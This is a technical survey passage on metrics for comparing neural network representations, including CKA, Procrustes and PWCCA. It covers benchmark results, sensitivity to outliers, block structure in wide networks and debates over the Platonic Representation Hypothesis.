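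A defender of CKA could argue that probe accuracy is the wrong test. It shows what a fitted readout can extract, but as we saw with linear readouts, the network itself may not use the same directions as the readout. This copy of BERT had not been trained to judge film reviews. The order of deletion also matters, because the smallest components were removed first, and a variance-weighted metric is least sensitive to their loss.

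Ding and colleagues themselves considered the two experiments a warm-up. They then built a more general procedure:

1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some respect, such as layer depth or seed.
2. Choose a measure of function, such as probe accuracy, and take the representation that scores highest on it as the reference.
3. For every other representation, record its distance from the reference and the difference in function.
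4. Compute the rank correlation between the two.

A metric does well if the representations it places further from the reference also differ more from it in function. The results below are Spearman rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement. A dash means the researchers couldn't compute PWCCA because the layers had more units than there were inputs.

| What varies | Measure of function | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
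|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer of BERT | Probe: does a passage answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer of BERT | Probe: film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe: film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both training seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
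| Both training seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed and layer of an image classifier | Probe: photographs in 100 classes | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Seed and layer of an image classifier | Probe: house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| Seed of an image classifier | Accuracy on corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

CKA did best when the layer varied, and PWCCA did best when the researchers deleted components or changed the fine-tuning seed. Procrustes was usually second and always close to the best. Ding and colleagues therefore recommended it as a neglected classical method that performs consistently well. The averages over the language tests are close, though, at 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. They are better evidence for using Procrustes as a default than for dropping the other two.

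The test with misleading sentence pairs also casts doubt on the specificity experiment. The test used 100 copies of BERT that started from the same pretrained weights and were fine-tuned (trained further) with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary examples, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs that share many words although neither sentence implies the other. All three metrics partly predicted these differences from activations on ordinary sentences alone. Some of what had looked like noise between seeds was therefore a real difference in function, which a metric should not ignore.

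Results on this test also differed greatly between layers, which the average does not show. At layer 7, CKA's correlation was 0.66, slightly above the 0.65 of the other two metrics. At layer 12, it was 0.19, compared with 0.47 for Procrustes and 0.57 for PWCCA. Resampling the 100 copies confirmed that PWCCA was ahead of Procrustes, and Procrustes ahead of CKA, in layers 8 to 12. In earlier layers, the differences were only sometimes significant.

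No metric did well on numerical reasoning or corrupted photographs. This may be partly because accuracy varied less between networks in these tests than it did on the misleading pairs. A difference in accuracy is also a crude ground truth. Two networks can both be right 60% of the time but make quite different mistakes, and a good metric should then report a distance between them even though their accuracies are equal. This problem is smaller, though still present, when the most accurate network is the reference, because the predictions of two networks that make few mistakes can't differ much.

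### Moving a few points

Ding and colleagues found that CKA reacts too little to some changes. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) show in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that it can also react very strongly to changes that leave nearly everything in place. They consider two representations similar if they differ in only one point, or if the same linear classifier separates the classes in both with the same margins.

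Their main theorem concerns a representation and a copy in which some of the inputs have moved a distance c in one direction. As c grows, this shift comes to dominate the copy. After centring, its Gram matrix approaches a multiple of hhᵀ, where h takes one value for the inputs that moved and another for those that didn't. If K is the original Gram matrix, CKA approaches hᵀKh / (‖h‖²‖K‖). Let q be the fraction of inputs that moved, m their mean activation vector before the move, and R the effective dimension of the original. Working out the terms gives

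CKA → q/(1 − q) × ‖m‖² / (average of ‖x‖²) × √R.

If a single input of typical length moves, the limit is √R/(n − 1), which is also the average score of a shuffled comparison when one of the two networks has an effective dimension of 1. With 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 10, the limit is 0.0003, even though the other 9,999 inputs haven't moved.

The input has to move a long way for this to happen. In the same example, if it moves in a direction that no other input uses, CKA falls to one half when the distance is about 74 times the typical length of an activation vector. Davari and colleagues suggest using Procrustes alongside CKA. Procrustes is somewhat more robust, falling to one half at about 173 times the typical length, but it still approaches a limit of 1/√(n − 1), or 0.01, as the input moves farther.

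Debiased CKA does better in this case. If the input moves in a direction that no other input uses, only its dot product with itself changes. The unbiased estimator leaves that term out, so debiased CKA stays at exactly 1. This isn't guaranteed if the input moves in a direction that other inputs use.

Davari and colleagues also tested shifting a larger group of points. They drew 10,000 points from a cube in 1,000 dimensions and another 10,000 from an adjacent cube, then shifted the second cube by up to 50 times its side length. Linear CKA between the original and shifted data quickly fell below 0.2, consistent with the theorem's limit of 0.11 for this case. RBF CKA also fell below 0.2, except with a very small bandwidth.

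They repeated this on a trained image classifier, using its last hidden layer's representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They found the boundaries that best separated the classes, then moved the representations of one class in a direction that crossed none of those boundaries. CKA fell to about zero, though one linear classifier could still sort both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but only at much greater distances.

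Whether CKA is wrong here depends on what we want it to measure. In the cube experiment, the centres of the two cubes started 1.1 apart, while a typical point lay about 9 from the overall centre, so the gap between the cubes was a minor feature of the data. The largest shift made it the main feature. CKA correctly reflected the large change in distances between inputs, but a classifier could still separate the data exactly as before. Such a shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the move.

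CKA's response to a single outlier is harder to defend, because most distances stay the same. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that the transformations they studied may never arise in many applications, and say they don't mean to question earlier work with CKA. Their warning applies mainly to networks whose training the analyst doesn't know or control, such as pretrained models downloaded from the internet. Outliers also occur naturally. Nguyen and colleagues had traced unexpectedly high CKA scores between the late layers of large image networks to a few dominant images, and massive activations in language models can have a similar effect.

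More recent work has adopted the outlier test as a requirement for new metrics. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) compares a representation with a copy in which 2% of the points have changed. The score should be close to 1 because the other 98% are identical. The paper uses artificial data and 10,000 representations from a vision transformer. It favours ordinal metrics, which depend on the order of distances and not on their size, and shows that the proportion of outliers limits their effect on these metrics, however far away the outliers are. Requiring a score close to 1 is sensible if we care about typical inputs, but less so if two networks behave differently only on rare inputs and we want to find those inputs.

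### Changing a score on purpose

Moving points by hand can change CKA without changing a classifier's decisions. Davari and colleagues then trained a network to do the same. They started with a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 85.9% accurate and computed its CKA map, the table of scores between every two of its layers. They continued training it to keep its original outputs while making the map match a target they chose. Whenever accuracy dropped too far, the procedure put more weight on preserving the outputs.

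| Target | Accuracy with linear CKA | Accuracy with RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| High similarity between the first and last layers | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| High similarity between all layers | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Low similarity between all layers | 85.4% | 84.3% |

They also produced maps that looked roughly like a Christmas tree, a carrot or a sword, from networks with accuracies of 85.3% to 85.7%. In another experiment, they gave wide image networks nearly the same map as a narrow one, and accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. A plot of the last hidden layer of the network trained for high similarity between all layers showed that part of one class had moved far away from all the other images. The training objective did not specify this shift, but training still led the network to the weakness described in the theorem.

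These experiments show that a network's accuracy doesn't determine its CKA map. They don't show how much the maps of ordinary networks vary, because ordinary training doesn't optimize for a particular map. Unchanged accuracy is also weak evidence that a network still works the same way. The manipulated networks might process images quite differently inside, in which case CKA should change.

Cloos and colleagues optimised data directly, without a network. They started with noise and adjusted it to match recordings from monkeys. As we saw in the discussion of linear readouts, the adjusted data could score close to 1 on CKA without containing the information a classifier needs for the monkeys' task. During the adjustment, they also tracked how well the data could predict each principal component of the recordings, which shows how much of the recordings' structure a given score requires.

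The optimisation always picked up the largest component first. With CKA, it captured the smaller ones only when the score was already very high, while with angular Procrustes it captured many of them much earlier. Our small network A, with units 3u1 and u2, shows how little a high CKA can require. Data that reproduce u1 perfectly and leave out u2 are the same as a copy of A with its smaller component deleted, so the formulas for deletion apply:

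| Score | Only the strong pattern reproduced |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.994 |
| Angular CKA | 0.93 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.95 |
| Angular Procrustes | 0.80 |

An optimiser could therefore push CKA above 0.99 with one of the two patterns missing. However, part of the contrast with angular Procrustes comes from the arccosine. CKA and Procrustes score 0.994 and 0.95 without the arccosine, and 0.93 and 0.80 when it is applied to both.

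The experiments on recordings showed the same pattern, and the variances of the target's components explained most of it. When Cloos and colleagues replaced the recordings with random numbers that had the same variances, the components appeared at nearly the same scores. An analyst can therefore estimate from the variances alone how many components a given score is likely to require.

The same work provides evidence against a universal threshold for a good score. For each metric, the researchers noted the score at which a classifier could recover 90% of the task information it could get from the recordings. For one set of recordings, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the metric. For angular Procrustes alone, it was about 0.5 in one experiment and more than 0.8 in another. The metrics also gave different rankings of trained recurrent networks by similarity to the monkeys'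 brain activity.

Cloos and colleagues point out that their method can't fully separate the behaviour of the metric from that of the optimiser, since a different algorithm might capture the components in another order. The formula for deleted components doesn't depend on any algorithm, so this limitation doesn't affect the main conclusion about CKA, that a score close to 1 is compatible with losing many small components.

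### Benchmarks with several ground truths

Each test so far has used one idea of similarity and only a few metrics. The *ReSi* benchmark applies six tests to 24 metrics, using 14 network designs and seven datasets. The networks process text, images or graphs (sets of linked items). The first five tests compare representations from the final hidden layer.

Two of the tests use the networks' predictions as the ground truth. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their seed. They checked whether pairs that a metric rated as less similar also differed more in accuracy, or in the probabilities they predicted for individual inputs.

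The other four tests take the way the researchers made the networks as the ground truth:

- **Random labels:** some groups of networks learned from correct labels, others from partly or completely random ones.
- **Shortcuts:** the training data contained artificial clues to the correct label, which were more reliable for some groups than for others.
- **Augmentation:** groups saw different amounts of altered training data.
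- **Layer order:** within one network, layers that are further apart should be less similar.

In the first three of these tests, two networks from the same group should be more similar than two from different groups. The benchmark measures this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pair within a group scores higher than every pair across groups. Random scores would give roughly the proportion of pairs that belong to the same group, 0.17 for five groups of five networks and 0.44 for two such groups. For the other tests, the table gives Spearman correlations, with signs chosen so that higher is better. In each cell, the first number is for BERT on film reviews and the second is for ResNet18, an image classifier. Jaccard similarity is a non-spectral metric that compares nearest neighbours, much like the mutual-neighbour metric in the simulations.

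| Test | Linear CKA | Procrustes | SVCCA | PWCCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | −0.08 / 0.29 | −0.33 / −0.02 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Difference in outputs | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.47 / 0.21 | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 0.55 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
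| Augmentation | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.61 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
| Layer order | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

No metric was best throughout these examples or the full benchmark. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity did best on images, and metrics based on nearest neighbours did best on graphs. Procrustes always ranked in the top half, which agrees with Ding and colleagues' finding that it is consistent but rarely the best. The CCA family did worse overall, and SVCCA didn't stand out anywhere.

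PWCCA's results on layer order resemble those from the layer-matching test. It perfectly ordered the layers of BERT, which all have the same width, but scored only 0.11 on ResNet18, whose layers differ in width. This fits the suggestion that unequal widths cause much of the trouble for CCA-based metrics, although the two networks also differ in many other ways.

The low correlations with accuracy are weak evidence against any metric. Ten networks give only 45 pairs, which aren't independent, and networks that differ only in their seed often have nearly the same accuracy. Most metrics correlated better with differences in individual outputs, which are a finer measure than accuracy.

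In the random-label test, CKA separated the groups of ResNet18 networks perfectly. Davari and colleagues had found high CKA scores between the early layers of a network trained on correct labels, one trained on random labels and one without any training, even though the filters in those layers, which determine the patterns they respond to, looked very different. The two results are compatible because the benchmark used the last hidden layer. The early layers may also be more alike than their filters suggest, since CKA compares distances between images, and quite different filters can preserve the same distances. Davari and colleagues instead took the filters and their usefulness as the ground truth.

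Preprocessing also made a large difference. On BERT with random labels, Procrustes distance scored 0.49 when the researchers divided each matrix by its norm and 0.86 when they didn't. The overall size of BERT's activations apparently helps show whether the network memorised random labels, and dividing by the norm removes that information. For a network that processes graphs, however, leaving out the division lowered the correlation with outputs from 0.63 to −0.18.

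The researchers checked that each group behaved as intended, for example that networks trained on shortcuts relied on them. They acknowledge that these checks don't establish what the networks represent, because two networks can behave identically and still work differently inside. They tested each metric only at its recommended settings, so a metric may rank low in the benchmark because its threshold or bandwidth was a poor choice for that task.

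A related test is whether a metric can tell families of network designs apart. Boix-Adserà and colleagues used this test on GULP, their readout-based distance, assuming that two networks from the same family should be closer than two from different families. The test is convenient because many pretrained networks from known families already exist. But besides differing in what they represent, families often differ in width and effective dimension, which both affect the chance baselines of CKA and CCA. A metric could therefore separate two families partly because their layers differ in size, even if it detected nothing about how they arrange the inputs.

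## What the scores have been taken to show about trained networks

Researchers have used similarity scores to argue that wider networks learn more similar representations, that large networks contain long runs of layers with nearly identical representations, and that the representations of vision and language models converge as the models grow. None of these comparisons had a known right answer to check against. The support for each claim depends on the metric and on what the scores would have been without any learned similarity.

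### Do wider networks learn more similar representations?

Morcos and colleagues, who introduced PWCCA, reported in 2018 that networks become more alike as their layers get wider. Kornblith and colleagues found the same with linear CKA when they compared ten networks on the CIFAR-10 test set at a range of widths. As width increased, the scores approached 1, and the scores for early layers levelled off at smaller widths than those for later layers.

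Chance similarity also rises with width, but probably not enough to explain this result. It is roughly the layers' effective dimension divided by the number of inputs, which here is 10,000 test images. A chance similarity of 0.5 would therefore require an effective dimension of about 5,000. If a few components carry most of the variance, as they often do in trained image networks, chance similarity is far lower. An effective dimension of 100, for example, would give 0.01.

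They also found that most networks were more similar to others of the same width than to the widest networks, which again counts against chance similarity. If the chance baseline were driving the trend, and wider layers had more effective dimensions, a narrow network should score higher when compared with a very wide network than with another narrow one.

Width might also make networks similar without any learning, which is harder to rule out. As we saw in the simulations, two layers that compute random weighted sums of the same k-dimensional inputs have a CKA of about d/(d + k), which approaches 1 as the width d grows. This could also explain why early layers level off first. A filter that covers a 3-by-3 patch of a colour image combines only 27 numbers, so a moderately wide first layer can preserve most of the distances between patches whatever its weights are.

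Random weights can't be the whole explanation either. For random layers of widths d and p, the score is about √[dp/((d + k)(p + k))]. Two layers with d = p = k score 0.5, but if one is replaced by a far wider layer, the score rises to 0.71. The formula therefore again predicts higher scores with the widest network, the opposite of what Kornblith and colleagues found. They also found that trained networks were much more similar to each other than to untrained ones, even when comparing early layers of networks trained on different datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

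The trend in their networks is therefore probably real, but we don't know how much of it comes from training. Scores for pairs of untrained networks at each width would help us find out.

### Blocks of near-identical layers

The same work gave early evidence for the second claim. Kornblith and colleagues made a network deeper by repeating its layers. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but larger increases reduced it. At eight times the original depth, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. The accuracy of classifiers fitted to each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers were adding little.

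Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, studied this more systematically in ResNets, image networks whose residual connections add a layer's input to its output. They computed the CKA between every pair of layers in a network and displayed the scores as a map. In small networks, the map looked like a checkerboard, because representations just after a residual connection resembled one another more than they resembled those in between. The maps of wider or deeper networks contained a large square of very high scores, which they called the block structure, usually in the later layers.

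The block structure depended on the network's size relative to its training data. When the researchers kept the design fixed and trained on fewer images, the structure appeared in narrower networks too. It also appeared in networks without residual connections.

Chance similarity doesn't explain the blocks, because Nguyen and colleagues used debiased CKA, which corrects for it. They needed the correction because they computed the scores in batches of 256 images to save memory. With ordinary CKA and batches that small, two unrelated layers, each with an effective dimension of 60, would score about 60/255 = 0.24.

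The blocks came from the first principal component. Inside a block, this component explained most of the variance and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. When the researchers removed it from every layer, the block almost disappeared from the CKA map. In networks without a block, the first component explained much less of the variance, and its similarity across layers didn't resemble the map.

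One component can almost completely determine the score. Suppose two layers each have one component with variance 900 and a hundred components with variance 1 each, and any component they don't share is uncorrelated with every component in the other layer.

| What the layers share | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the large component | 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Only the hundred small components | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

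If the layers share only the large component, removing it lowers CKA from 0.9999 to 0. A map based on Procrustes similarity would still show a block here, but one based on CCA would not.

CKA can't show whether the layers in a block are redundant, because two layers with a score near 1 may differ in every small component. Nguyen and colleagues therefore measured performance directly. Linear probes improved little from one layer to the next inside a block. Deleting parts of the network's middle stage, while keeping the residual connections, hardly affected accuracy in networks with a block, but did affect it in networks without one. These results suggest redundancy, but the layers in a block still computed nonlinear functions of their inputs, and their ReLU units were about as sparse as those elsewhere.

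In the follow-up paper *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen and Raghu (2022) traced the dominant component to a small group of images with similar simple statistics, which they call dominant datapoints. Using artificial images, they confirmed that such statistics dominate how inputs are arranged inside a block. The block appears early in training, but its representations and the images that dominate them keep changing substantially. If a few images supply most of a component's variance, leaving them out of the comparison should have much the same effect as deleting the component, so it is worth computing a CKA map both with and without them.

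The blocks also complicate the claim about width. When Nguyen and colleagues compared wide or deep networks trained from different seeds, the layers outside the blocks were somewhat similar, but those inside were highly dissimilar. If the scores are taken at face value, very wide networks can be less alike than narrow ones.

But that conclusion also depends on the metric. Nguyen and Raghu found that the dominant images can differ between seeds. In the second row of the table, the two networks share everything except one large component each, and their CKA is 0.0001. The low scores between seeds could therefore come from networks that represent a few images differently and the rest very similarly, or from networks that share almost nothing. Comparing the networks again after removing each one's first component would help distinguish these cases.

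The networks' predictions provide evidence that doesn't depend on any similarity metric. Nguyen and colleagues trained 100 deep and 100 wide networks on CIFAR-10 with nearly the same average accuracy. The two groups tended to get different images wrong, and the differences were much larger than chance would produce. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, wide networks were slightly better at recognising scenes and deep ones at consumer goods. These differences were only about 0.3 percentage points, but they show that networks with the same accuracy can behave differently.

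### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In the most ambitious claim, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks, even those trained on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that larger and more capable models recover more of the reality that produced them.

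To test this, they compared language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with vision models trained in several ways. Each vision model processed 1,024 images from Wikipedia and each language model processed their captions, so row i of both activation matrices corresponded to the same image and caption. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

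"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared language models with vision models using mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. This metric ignores how far away the neighbours are and how the models arrange the other items. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models. Those that shared more neighbours with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

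Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, but they report that it showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They switched to comparing nearest neighbours because CKA seemed too strict. It takes every pair of items into account, and they doubted that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, mattered. They also tested a compromise called CKNNA, which applies the CKA formula only to pairs of items that are near neighbours in both models. With all 1,024 items as neighbours, CKNNA is the same as ordinary CKA. The trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours.

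The original evidence for convergence therefore rested mainly on local agreement, but the accompanying theory predicts more. It describes an idealised world of discrete events, in which every image and every caption corresponds to exactly one event. It considers models that learn to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. In this world, the dot product of two representations in such a model approaches the pointwise mutual information of the two events, plus a constant. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how much more often the events occur together than they would by chance. It is the same whether we observe the events as images or as text, so an image model and a text model end up with the same table of dot products, apart from the constant.

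Centring removes the constant, so the linear CKA of two such models would be 1. If real models were approaching this ideal, CKA should rise along with neighbour overlap. A weak CKA trend is a problem for this explanation, but not for the broader observation that neighbour overlap is increasing. Huh and colleagues present the theory as only one candidate and acknowledge that real captions leave out much of what is in an image.

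The agreement was also far from complete. The highest overlap was about 0.16, meaning that the best-matched models shared about 1.6 of ten neighbours on average. The chance level for a single pair of layers was about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

Two models can score 0.16 without agreeing on fine distinctions. Suppose they sort the 1,024 items into the same 16 equal topics but arrange the 64 items within each topic independently. In each model, an item's ten neighbours are then chosen at random from the other 63 items in its topic, so the expected overlap is 10/63, or about 0.16. We don't know that real models work this way.

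### What calibration changed

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models, again with 1,024 image-caption pairs. Layer widths ranged from about 0.2 to 8 times the number of inputs, so raw CKA could vary greatly by chance alone. They calibrated the highest score over all pairs of layers by shuffling which images went with which captions. For each metric, they then correlated both the raw and the calibrated scores with the language models' capability.

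| Metric | Model pairs | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 204 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| RV coefficient | 48 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 204 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent global convergence came from width and the search over layers. They instead propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, according to which networks are converging on which items are close to each other, not on one overall arrangement.

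A small, steady increase in a score can produce a high correlation, because correlation measures how consistently the score rises, not how much. The raw correlation of 0.86 for CKA could therefore be compatible with the very weak trend that Huh and colleagues saw. Differences in preprocessing may also have contributed to the apparent conflict. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure (2026)* says that the link between performance and similarity is limited to nearest-neighbour overlap. That fits the calibrated results for CKA, although CKNNA shows the same trend.

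The calibrated correlations are weaker evidence against global convergence than they appear. The 204 pairs seem to combine 12 language models with 17 vision models, so there are only 12 levels of language capability. With 12 independent points, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, so a correlation of 0.45 neither establishes a trend nor rules one out. The correlations also depend on which models are compared. The RV coefficient is identical to linear CKA on centred data, so their rows differ because one uses 48 pairs and the other uses 204.

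The result for debiased CKA is harder to interpret because the metric already averages about zero for unrelated layers, yet its raw scores still had a correlation of 0.65 with capability. Part of that correlation may come from taking the highest score over many pairs of layers, which debiasing doesn't correct. Calibration subtracts a threshold near the top of the range of chance scores, so it can weaken a trend if chance scores vary more in larger models, even when their average is zero. Debiasing and calibration gave nearly the same answers in the simulations, but in trained networks the size of the remaining trend depends on whether we use debiasing, calibration or both.

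The models share some global structure, but the calibrated scores don't show it increasing consistently as language models improve. All 204 pairs scored above chance, on global as well as local metrics, and most had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles.

The local result has held up better. The correlations for neighbour overlap hardly changed after calibration. When Gröger and colleagues compared language models with VideoMAE, a family of video models, calibrated CKA showed no trend, but neighbour overlap increased with language capability, though only for the two largest video models. The researchers suggest that the smaller video models limited the agreement whichever language model they were paired with.

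They also argue that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. Their evidence is that most pairs were not significantly above chance after calibration when compared using RBF CKA with a very small bandwidth, 0.1. This test may reveal little about distances in general, because the kernel falls to about 0.000004 at a distance of five times the bandwidth, so only the very closest items can affect the comparison. The raw scores were near 1, as expected when the kernel table is almost the identity matrix. At larger bandwidths, similarity was significant, although it didn't keep rising with capability after calibration.

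Gröger and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a weaker form of the Platonic one, because two models with the same overall arrangement must also have the same neighbours. That is true when the arrangements match exactly, but a high CKA doesn't guarantee the same neighbours. Two layers can have a CKA of 0.9999 when they share a component of variance 900 but not their other hundred components. Many items lie close together along the shared component, so the other hundred largely determine which items are nearest.

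### What comparing existing models can't settle

Some of the disagreement is about what the models supposedly converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis (2026)* accepts that different models share semantic structure but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that the probability distribution over events in the world is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. Huh and colleagues describe convergence to a representation of that distribution but, according to the critics, never make clear what this representation is.

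*The Concept of Representation in ML (2026)* raises an older philosophical difficulty, the disjunction problem. If an internal state responds to horses and also to cows seen in poor light, does it represent horses, or horses-or-cows? Comparing covariances can't answer this, because two networks may respond alike to the same inputs under either interpretation. Shuffling can't answer it either, because it can show only that two models match better than chance, and both may be tracking something that accompanies the objects, such as a common background. The paper suggests studying how a system uses its representations in a task.

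No one knows how similar these models are, because similarity has no ground-truth scale. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their results show the presence or absence of evidence for convergence, not proof of it. The scores also describe only one set of inputs. Models may easily sort a thousand Wikipedia images in the same way because the subjects are so varied, but the same models might differ on a thousand photographs of birds.

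A more capable language model is usually also larger, wider and deeper, and has often learned from more data. Comparing models within one family helps, because they share much of their training, but size still changes along with capability. Models from different laboratories may have learned from overlapping parts of the web, which could make them similar whether or not they had recovered anything about the world. Huh and colleagues add two other possible causes of similarity. Developers often try to build systems that mimic human reasoning and performance, and a model's success can depend on how well it suits the available hardware.

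In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more of 19 classification tasks had more similar neighbours in their representations. But 17 of the models were vision transformers, many trained on large datasets, and 61 were older ResNet designs, many trained on small or artificial datasets. If most of the strongest models were transformers, part of their similarity could come from their common design.

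Huh and colleagues used a language model to shorten detailed image descriptions to various lengths, then compared the same vision and language models on each version. Longer descriptions gave higher neighbour overlap. Differences in model size or training can't explain this, because the models stayed the same. Missing information in short captions therefore accounts for some of the gap between vision and language models.

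They also compared CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with text, with versions of it further trained to classify images. CLIP was more similar to language models than the other vision models were, but the similarity fell after the further training. This suggests that the training objective matters, although the new training data may also have contributed. A test of convergence with scale would need to vary model size while holding data and training fixed, and neither comparison did this.
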